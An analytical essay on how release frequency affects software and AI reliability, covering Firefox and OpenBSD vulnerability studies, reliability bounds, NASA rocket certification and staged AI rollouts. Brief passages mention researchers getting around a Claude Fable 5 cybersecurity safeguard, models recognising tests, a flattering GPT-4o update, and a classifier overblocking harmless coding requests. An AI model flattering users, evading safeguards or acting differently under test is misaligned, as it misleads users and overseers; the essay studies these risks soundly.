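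When Mozilla shortened its release schedule, it also changed how it developed and tested new versions. Each version spent at least 18 weeks in development and testing, with several versions in progress at once. It passed through three test channels, with roughly 100,000, 1 million and 10 million users, before reaching everyone else. Mozilla also automated much of its release process, while the number of volunteers running manual tests fell from more than a thousand to about thirty. The study suggests that a well-tested product can move to frequent releases without crashing more often, but it can't show what would have happened if Mozilla had only shortened the schedule.

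### Vulnerabilities in Firefox's old and new code

In January 2012 Mozilla began offering organisations an extended-support version of Firefox, which received new features about once a year and little except security fixes in between. *Moving Targets*, a 2014 paper by Clark, Collis and colleagues, compared vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker can exploit) in this version and the rapid-release version.

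Each rapid release added 290,000 lines of code on average and removed 160,000, so about a tenth of the code base changed every six weeks. An extended-support update added about 4,700 lines. Yet over the same period, 465 known vulnerabilities affected the rapid releases and 420 affected the extended-support versions. All but 45 of the 465 affected both, so about 90% came from older code that the two shared.

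Only five of those 45 were introduced in the current version and found before the next one replaced it. Clark and colleagues suggest that frequent changes protect users because attackers need time to study new code.

But six weeks may be too short a time to find most new vulnerabilities. Firefox 19 introduced 35, and researchers and attackers had disclosed only about 30% of them before version 21 came out 12 weeks later. Most of the code in one version also carries over to the next, so a vulnerability that nobody finds in six weeks usually remains in the next version.

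Firefox's overall disclosure rate rose from an average of 22 vulnerabilities per six weeks in the two years before the switch to faster releases to 30 afterwards. Most were in old code, and the count for a single six-week period ranged from 0 to 76, so the increase could be due to chance or to more people looking for vulnerabilities.

### The quiet period after a release

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) had earlier found signs of the same delay in many other programs. It examined 700 releases of 38 popular products, including operating systems, browsers and server software. The median time from a release to its first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability was 110 days.

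In 62% of releases, the first vulnerability took longer to appear after release than the second took to appear after the first. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. If only code quality mattered, the first wait should be the shortest, because the easiest vulnerabilities to find are still there. Clark and colleagues call the longer first wait the honeymoon effect and attribute it mainly to the time attackers need to become familiar with a release.

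Code from earlier versions seems to shorten the quiet period before people find a new version's first vulnerability. Of these first vulnerabilities, 77% also affected an earlier version. The ratio of the two waits was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability came from new code.

The effect is weaker than it first appears. If vulnerabilities arrived at random at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second about half the time, so 62% is only moderately above chance. The 700 releases are not independent, because many are versions of the same product. Some new versions contained vulnerabilities that were already public on release day. Counting these vulnerabilities reduces the median quiet period to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0.

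A quiet period of 110 days would be longer than the median gap of 75 days between OpenAI's flagships. An AI version with no known security problems when its successor arrives may therefore seem secure only because attackers haven't had time to understand it. But attackers can often try prompts that worked on older models, so the quiet period could be much shorter for AI than for conventional software.

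### Does old code become safer?

Code should become safer with age if engineers keep removing faults and add few new ones. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security high priority. They traced 140 vulnerabilities through 15 versions released over seven and a half years, using the code's history to find when each was introduced.

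At least 61% of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since the first, and 62% of the vulnerabilities had been there from the start. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, so the old code seemed to become safer, but slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original vulnerabilities, and longer if many remained undiscovered.

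Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were looking for vulnerabilities or how hard, so the decline might be partly due to less searching. Their result also doesn't hold for every program. Eric Rescorla had earlier found no clear decline in three of four operating systems, but his data on when vulnerabilities first appeared were less reliable. *Software Security Economics* likewise found no evidence in three software systems that developers were fixing vulnerabilities at a declining rate.

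A later study with a much longer record supports the OpenBSD result. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, but new code was not necessarily safer than older code had been when new. Firefox had nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities per line as OpenBSD, but its vulnerabilities survived for less time on average. Shi and colleagues suggest that Firefox's larger developer community, test versions and mature bug-tracking system may explain why its vulnerabilities were found sooner.

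Some of the apparent improvement may come from the study's end date. Researchers had up to 22 years to find vulnerabilities in the oldest code but only months to find them in the newest, so recent versions will look safer than they are.

In 2022, Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated that vulnerabilities in large open-source projects survive for about four years on average, ranging from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome, to seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about ten flagship models in two years. If flaws in AI models took as long to find, most would still be unknown when the next flagship came out.

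### Surveys of delivery speed

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software professionals from many organisations. It asks how often their teams release changes to users, how long a change takes to reach them, what share of changes cause a failure that needs immediate repair, and how long recovery takes. It then groups teams with similar answers. These are the four groups in its 2024 *Accelerate State of DevOps Report*.

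| Group | How often teams release | Changes that fail | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Whenever needed, often several times a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | Daily to weekly | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | Monthly to every six months | 40% | A week to a month |

The fastest teams have the lowest failure rate and the slowest have the highest, but the high group's changes fail twice as often as the medium group's.

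A team with a lower failure rate per change can also have more failures. A team that releases once a day and has 5% of its releases fail has about 1.5 failures a month, while one that releases every three months and has 40% fail has about 0.13. But if the first team recovers within an hour and the second takes a week, the first spends at most 1.5 hours a month in a failed state, and the second about 22. Frequent releases may therefore mean more failures but less time in a failed state, provided that the team notices and repairs failures quickly.

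The survey can't show that releasing faster makes software more stable. Its figures are respondents' own estimates, and skill and good automated tests may make a team both faster and more reliable. The 2024 report also found that teams using more AI had slightly slower and less stable delivery. DORA suggested that AI makes it easy to write a lot of code at once, and larger changes are riskier. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI use was associated with faster but still less stable delivery.

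### An upper bound on the failure rate

A result that Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield published in 1996 helps to explain why the size of each release matters. Suppose that a program starts with N faults, people use it in the same way throughout, and engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. After time t, the expected failure rate is at most

N / (e × t),

where e is about 2.718. The derivation takes two steps:

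1. A fault that causes failures at rate λ is still present after time t with probability e^(−λt), so it contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate.
2. This contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), so N faults contribute at most N/(et).

A fault that causes frequent failures has probably been found and fixed by time t, and one that rarely causes failures adds little to the failure rate, so the faults that add the most are those in between. The bound is useful because it doesn't require knowing how often each fault causes a failure.

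For example, if a program has 1,000 faults, its users will see at most about 4.1 failures a day on average after 90 days, and at most half that after 180. If it had ten times as many users from the start, the bound on failures per interaction would be ten times lower, but the bound on failures per day would be the same.

OpenBSD provides a rough check. Ozment and Schechter counted 87 of the original vulnerabilities, and a statistical model they fitted to their data suggested that these were 67.6% of the total, which would be about 129. With that total, the bound would be about 33 reports in the second half of the study, and the actual number was 28. However, the fitted model put the rate at the end of the study at 0.024 reports a day, above the bound of 0.017. The estimate of 129 may be too low, or people may have searched harder over time, which would break the assumption of constant use.

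### What happens with frequent releases?

Now suppose that the developer releases a new version every T days, and each release adds N faults without disturbing the old ones. Just before the next release, the newest faults have been in use for T days, those from the release before for 2T, and so on. After J releases the bound is

(N / (eT)) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/J).

The first term in the brackets comes from the newest release. Each earlier release adds a smaller term, because engineers have had more time to find its faults. After eight releases the sum is about 2.7, so the newest release accounts for 37% of the bound.

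The effect of releasing more often depends on whether smaller releases add fewer faults. The table gives the bound after 720 days under two assumptions. In the middle column, every release adds 1,000 faults, however soon it follows the last one. In the right-hand column, the developer adds 1,000 faults every 90 days, divided among the releases in that period.

| Time between releases | Failures per day if each release adds 1,000 faults | Failures per day if faults are proportional to time |
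|---|---|---|
| 360 days | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| 90 days | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 45 days | 27.6 | 13.8 |
| 30 days | 46.3 | 15.4 |

Halving the interval between releases from 90 to 45 days doubles the leading term, N/(eT), if each release still adds 1,000 faults. The whole bound rises more, by a factor of 2.5, because there are also twice as many releases. If each release adds 500 faults instead, the leading term stays the same and the bound rises by about a quarter.

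These figures apply at the end of each interval, when the newest faults have had the most use. Failures can be much more common just after a release. Nine days after a release with 1,000 new faults, the bound on failures from those faults alone is 41 a day.

Firefox's new schedule resembled the proportional case, since Khomh and colleagues found that a major version on the new schedule added about as much code as a minor version had on the old one. The bound is therefore compatible with their finding that crashes did not become more common, although they could not measure how many faults each version added.

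Smaller changes may not always contain proportionately fewer faults. Across eight OpenBSD versions, Ozment and Schechter found a correlation of 0.53 between the number of new or altered lines and the number of vulnerabilities discovered in those lines within four years. With so few versions, the correlation could easily be due to chance.

### Starting again with a new system

A developer that replaces the whole system removes the old faults but introduces new ones with no history of use. In the model, operating time starts again from zero for every fault.

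Suppose that a system has 8,000 faults in all, counting those that engineers have already fixed. After 720 days, the bound depends on when the faults entered:

- If all 8,000 were there from the start and the developer added no more, the bound is 4.1 failures a day.
- If they arrived in eight releases of 1,000, one every 90 days, it is 11.1.
- If the developer replaced the whole system every 90 days with another that had 8,000 faults, it is 32.7.

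When each version is replaced after 90 days, the bound returns to 32.7 at the end of each version's run, no matter how many versions came before. To make up for the lost experience, the developer would have to build systems with fewer faults.

Many updates fall between these cases. Suppose that each release replaces a random share r of the 8,000 faults, including fixed ones, with new faults. After many releases, the bound settles at

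(N / (eT)) × r × ln(1/r) / (1 − r).

| Share of faults replaced by each release | Failures per day just before the next release |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 8.4 |
| 50% | 22.7 |
| 100% | 32.7 |

Replacing a tenth of the faults gives a bound about a quarter as large as replacing all of them, so even a fairly small change can undo much of the benefit of long use.

### Which case does AI resemble?

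A new base model is close to a full replacement of the old one, although some old faults may return because developers reuse training data and methods. Developers also keep their tests for past faults, an advantage that the Bishop–Bloomfield model leaves out.

The share of faults that a post-training update replaces is harder to estimate, because even an update meant to change one kind of answer can affect unrelated conversations. The share could be 1% or 50%, and the number of changed weights doesn't show which.

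Conventional software has a milder form of this problem. According to research by Ali Almossawi that Clark and colleagues cite, a change to one randomly chosen Firefox file could directly affect eight files on average and indirectly affect more than 1,500. Engineers can trace those connections through the code, but they have no comparable way to trace how a language model's weights produce its behaviour.

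A faster release cadence affects AI products differently, depending on how much each update disturbs their behaviour. If a developer divides the same post-training work into smaller updates, and each one disturbs proportionately less, releasing more often should do little harm. But if every training run disturbs behaviour widely, whatever its purpose, more runs will introduce more faults. The range of regressions in past updates suggests that developers can't assume smaller updates will disturb proportionately less.

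### Where the model fails for AI

The model assumes that engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, which is its most serious weakness when applied to AI. A programmer can often fix the line of code that caused a crash without changing the rest, but a flaw in a language model may be spread over many weights that also produce useful behaviour. Retraining may remove the flaw, make it rarer, or hide it from the developer's tests, and it may also create another.

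Repairs to weights also have to wait for a new version. At 500 million interactions a day, a one-in-a-million fault causes about 500 failures a day until the developer acts. In the Bishop–Bloomfield model it would cause only one, because the model assumes that each fault is fixed as soon as it causes a failure. Without repairs, a version's failure rate doesn't fall while it's in service, and the bound doesn't apply. Filters and system prompt changes come closer to that assumption because a developer can add them without retraining, but people may find another way to trigger the same flaw.

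Many failures also go unnoticed. If each failure has only a probability p of leading to the removal of its fault, the same derivation gives a bound of

N / (e × p × t).

If only one failure in a thousand leads to a repair, the bound for 1,000 faults after 90 days rises from 4.1 failures a day to about 4,100.

It is also hard to estimate how many faults a model has. For conventional software, engineers can roughly estimate the number from the length of the program. Ozment and Schechter cite three to six defects per thousand lines of well-written code, which would mean at least 30,000 in the 10 million lines of the first OpenBSD version they studied. Nobody has a similar figure per billion weights, and it isn't clear what would count as one fault. A tendency to invent sources could count as a single fault, or as a separate one for every subject on which the model does it.

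## How could versions gain more experience before they are replaced?

The most direct way to give a version more experience is to leave it unchanged and in service for longer, but its users then wait longer for improvements. Developers can also use methods that don't have to slow releases, such as trying a new version on less dangerous work first or keeping better records of what happens once people use it.

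### Seven flights of the same rocket

NASA (2023) sorts the rockets it hires into three risk categories, partly by flight history. A category 1 rocket has flown rarely or never in its current configuration. Category 2 requires a demonstrated reliability of 89%, and category 3 requires 95%. The most valuable missions, such as Europa Clipper, need a category 3 rocket, while cheap, low-priority satellites can fly on a rocket with no flight record.

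These thresholds may require less evidence than they seem to. A rocket that succeeds 89% of the time has about an even chance of six successes in a row, and one that succeeds 95% of the time has about an even chance of 14. So 6 and 14 straight successes would demonstrate those reliabilities with 50% confidence. Demonstrating them with 95% confidence would take 26 and 59 flights without a failure.

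New rocket designs can also build up a record by carrying payloads that can tolerate more risk. *NASA, NRO, USAF establish strategy for certifying new expendable launch vehicles* (2011) describes a strategy under which US agencies may put such payloads on newer rockets, which gives new companies a chance to gain experience.

NASA was stricter about astronauts, requiring seven successful flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 Block 5 in "crew configuration" before it would put a crew on board, according to Klotz's *First Falcon 9 Block 5 Doesn’t Count For Commercial Crew Certification*. Block 5, a version of the rocket with more than 100 upgrades, first flew in May 2018, but that flight did not count. Spaceflight Now's *New helium tank for SpaceX crew launches still waiting to fly* reported that SpaceX was still working on a safer tank for crewed launches.

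The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2017*, written by independent advisers to NASA, explains why to insist on one configuration. Certification means that the configuration is "known and fixed" and that each vehicle flown matches it.

After seven flights without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 35%. NASA wanted the risk of losing a crew on a 210-day mission to be no more than 1 in 270. By the rule of three, showing that from flights alone would take about 810 flights without a failure. The seven flights could reveal only fairly common faults, and NASA relied on engineering analysis and ground tests for the rest.

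NASA's crew programme was already late. GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program*, a 2018 report by US government auditors, found it was possible that neither SpaceX nor Boeing would be certified before August 2020, which could leave the United States without access to the International Space Station for at least nine months. Many of the delays were unrelated to the seven flights. SpaceX first flew astronauts in May 2020, two years after Block 5's debut, but in the meantime it launched satellites on the same type of rocket.

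Those satellite launches were still revealing faults years later. In July 2024, an upper stage failed on a launch of SpaceX's own Starlink satellites after a cracked sensor line leaked liquid oxygen. SpaceNews reported that NASA planned to rigorously certify the changes before the next crew flew. That crew launched in September, and the upper stage malfunctioned in a different way after delivering them. The safety panel then urged SpaceX to stay vigilant as it launched more often, according to SpaceNews.

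A similar rule for AI could let a new version answer everyday questions from its release day, but keep it out of hospitals and water plants until the same weights, system prompt and safeguards had a long enough clean record. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* takes this approach to AI in aviation, starting with experimental aircraft and small drones. But a million requests for recipes reveal little about how a version would advise a doctor, whereas a satellite launch uses most of the same hardware as a crewed one.

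Delaying a new version for everyone is harder to justify, because people keep using the old version with its known flaws. Suppose the old version makes a harmful mistake once in 10 million interactions, or 50 times a day, and its successor has a 90% chance of halving that rate and a 10% chance of being worse. If the successor would halve the rate, a 90-day delay allows 2,250 avoidable mistakes. Releasing it immediately causes fewer mistakes on average unless a worse successor would add more than 225 a day.

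The delay also adds nothing to the successor's record. To learn about the successor, the developer has to test it or let some people use it.

### Letting use grow with the evidence

In a staged release, a version starts with few users and gets more as its record improves. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in a limited preview on 26 June 2026 and to the public 13 days later, on 9 July. The ETOPS rules for airlines also use stages, but each lasts 12 months.

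Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a method for self-driving cars that bases the size of each deployment stage on the driving record so far. The operator starts with a small fleet. As the cars drive without failures, conservative Bayesian inference gives a rising lower bound on the probability that the fleet will get through the next period safely, and the operator can expand the fleet accordingly.

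A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose that an assessor has a confidence of P that a version can't produce a certain failure at all. If it can, it does so with an unknown probability p in each interaction. After n interactions without the failure, the probability of getting through another m is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − p)^(n + m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − p)^n].

The conservative assessor chooses the value of p that minimizes the result. The table gives the results when P is 90%.

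| Size of the next stage | Worst-case probability of no failure |
|---|---|
| A tenth of all use so far | 99.6% |
| Equal to all use so far | 97.4% |
| Nine times all use so far | 92.9% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

The result depends on the ratio of new use to past use, so developers should expand access to a version with a short record in small steps. Suppose a 13-day preview handles 1% of a popular version's eventual traffic, or 65 million interactions. If the developer then releases the version to everyone, it will handle 500 million interactions on the first day, nearly eight times as many as in the whole preview. The worst-case probability of avoiding the failure that day is about 93%.

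The developer could instead double the version's total use every three days. After five stages, or 15 days, the version would be ready for full traffic. The delay would be a fifth of the median gap between OpenAI's flagship releases.

Staging means fewer people encounter a flaw before the developer can respond, though it doesn't make the flaw less likely to exist. A flaw that causes one failure in 10 million interactions would cause about two failures a day in the first three-day stage, compared with 50 a day at full traffic.

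This protection is weaker if the early users are unusual. Companies that join a preview to test a coding agent may never discuss self-harm with it or ask it about medicines. Three days may also be too short for anyone to notice a security flaw in code the version wrote. And if the developer changes the weights between stages, it has to start the calculation again with less confidence.

### More time for outside testers

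Many developers let outside organisations test a version before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the access times that developers and testers had disclosed by April 2026. The list is a rough guide, because many developers never disclose access times, and miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked only part of it.

| Model | Tester | Disclosed time |
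|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with access from four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
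| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days of access as appropriate for most kinds of serious risk. Of the access periods in the table, only GPT-5's four weeks meets that standard.

Short access limits what testers can conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first copy of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments.

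Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Several often share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they can't run large or thorough tests in that time. Companies also give access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side".

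Even a long test adds almost nothing to a version's total number of interactions. A million test questions would equal about three minutes of a popular version's use. But testers can choose the questions, so with enough computing power they could run 30,000 simulated emergencies in days. Ordinary use in the earlier example would take 600 days to supply as many real ones.

The simulated cases would be weaker evidence than real ones, because many might be variations on a few scripts and the model might recognise them as tests. Good tests are also expensive to make. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a realistic cybersecurity test would require undisclosed software flaws that can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

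An AI developer could test each version for longer without releasing versions less often if it worked on several at once, as Mozilla did with Firefox. But each version, along with any improvements in its safety training, would reach users a few weeks later. A competitor that tested less could attract users in those weeks, and the average interaction might then involve a less tested model than before.

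Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thinks release is no longer the important point for preventing harm, since a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. Testing by outsiders during training would deal with that problem and give testers more time. But the weights would still be changing, so the results would apply only partly to the finished version.

### Keeping old versions for critical work

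A developer can release new versions often and still let hospitals or banks keep an old one. OpenAI kept GPT-4 available to developers for 1,319 days while it released and retired many newer models. The developer can also return to an old version if an update fails. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it still had the previous version.

The FAA distinguishes between learned AI, which stays fixed while in use, and learning AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can examine learned AI before it goes into an aircraft and monitor it afterwards. A designer may use operating data to train an update, but every update needs its own safety assurance, so the speed of that work limits how often the designer can replace a version. Nobody can approve each version of learning AI separately, so assurance would have to cover the learning process, and the FAA considers this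 a research problem.

By this definition, a language model version with fixed weights is learned AI. In principle, a hospital could approve one version and build up years of experience with it. If the hospital and similar users sent it a total of 50 high-stakes requests a day for three years without a failure, that record would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 18,000, compared with one in 1,500 after 90 days.

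Simply keeping a version on sale for longer would add much less experience. If use halves every 42 days, the second three months add only about 23% as much experience as the first three. To gain more, critical users would have to agree to stay with the same version, and its developer would have to keep servers available for it.

A version used only for critical work may also gain less operating experience than the one everyone else uses. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel raised this concern about a heavier helium tank that SpaceX was considering as a backup. If only NASA's missions used the tank, astronauts would fly on a special Falcon 9 that flew relatively rarely, and the panel wanted NASA to assess the hazards of this carefully.

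Old versions also keep their faults. Mozilla could send security fixes to its extended-support version of Firefox without adding new features, but an AI developer that retrains the weights to remove a flaw creates a new version. If the developer leaves the weights unchanged, attackers have years to study the flaw. The model's knowledge goes out of date too, which could be dangerous if, for example, doctors stop recommending a drug that the model still suggests.

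### The return of Claude Fable 5

A developer can correct some problems by adding safeguards around the model, without changing its weights. Anthropic did this after the US government's intervention in June 2026.

Anthropic had designed Claude Fable 5 to block malicious cybersecurity requests, but researchers at Amazon reported a way around one of its safeguards. On 12 June, three days after launch, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

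Lacsina points out in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that the model was essentially the same. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller program that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests. When it finds one, it blocks it, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique that led to the export controls.

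What people had learned from Fable 5's first few days still applied to its weights, which had not changed, but applied less well to the product as a whole. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding requests than before. BridgeMind, which tests coding models, said that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because so many tasks now went to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody had independently verified BridgeMind's results.

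A safeguard can gain experience over several versions. If a developer kept one filter in front of four successive versions, each with 45 billion interactions, the filter would have a record of 180 billion interactions. It could also reduce the risk from each version. Suppose a version makes a fatal mistake in one high-stakes interaction in 1,500, and the filter catches 99% of these mistakes. A fatal mistake would then get through in one high-stakes interaction in 150,000. But a filter built on a similar language model might fail on the same inputs as the version, and after each retuning for a new version, some of the filter's earlier record would no longer apply.

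The suspension also shows why restricting a single model may not help. Anthropic said that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Anyone looking for them could have used one of those models during the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. Fable 5's ordinary users also had to go elsewhere during that time, and it gained no experience.

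### Reports that name the version

People learn more about a version from longer service only if they can tell which failures came from it. Suppose a developer serves two versions, each with 10 billion interactions, and receives 20 reports of a certain failure. If the reports show that all 20 failures came from the second version, the upper bound on the first version's failure rate is one in 3.3 billion interactions. If the reports don't show which version failed, a cautious assessor has to allow that all 20 may have come from the first. The upper bound on the first version's rate is then about one in 340 million, nearly ten times higher.

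A complaint that gives only the product name and the month may not identify the model version, because OpenAI sometimes changes the model behind ChatGPT mid-month. Public collections have the same problem. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies largely on news articles, which often name only the product or the company. The developer can usually identify the version from its own records, but outsiders can't.

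Salako and Muhammad describe a useful record for a self-driving car's safety monitor. Every time the monitor makes a decision, the car would log the software version, the input and the driving conditions. Reviewers would then use what happened next to judge whether the decision was right. This is feasible on a large scale. In a US trial of vehicles that communicate with one another, researchers recorded data ten times a second along with video, and analysts later sorted the alerts into correct, false and missed ones.

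For a chatbot, the equivalent would be the exact snapshot, the system prompt, the safeguards and tools in use, and the conversation. If labels for everything except the conversation took up 100 bytes per interaction, the labels for 45 billion interactions would fit on a single large hard drive (about 4.5 terabytes). Conversations take far more space and often contain private information, so a developer might keep full copies only when somebody reports a failure. It would then have less information about failures that nobody noticed at the time.

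Safeguards make the records harder to interpret. If a self-driving car's monitor applies the brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad suggest reconstructing what would have happened without the intervention, although the answer depends on the simulation. Similarly, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, nobody learns how Fable 5 would have replied, so Anthropic learns less about the model as its safeguards improve. Anthropic could address this by privately running a sample of blocked requests through the model.
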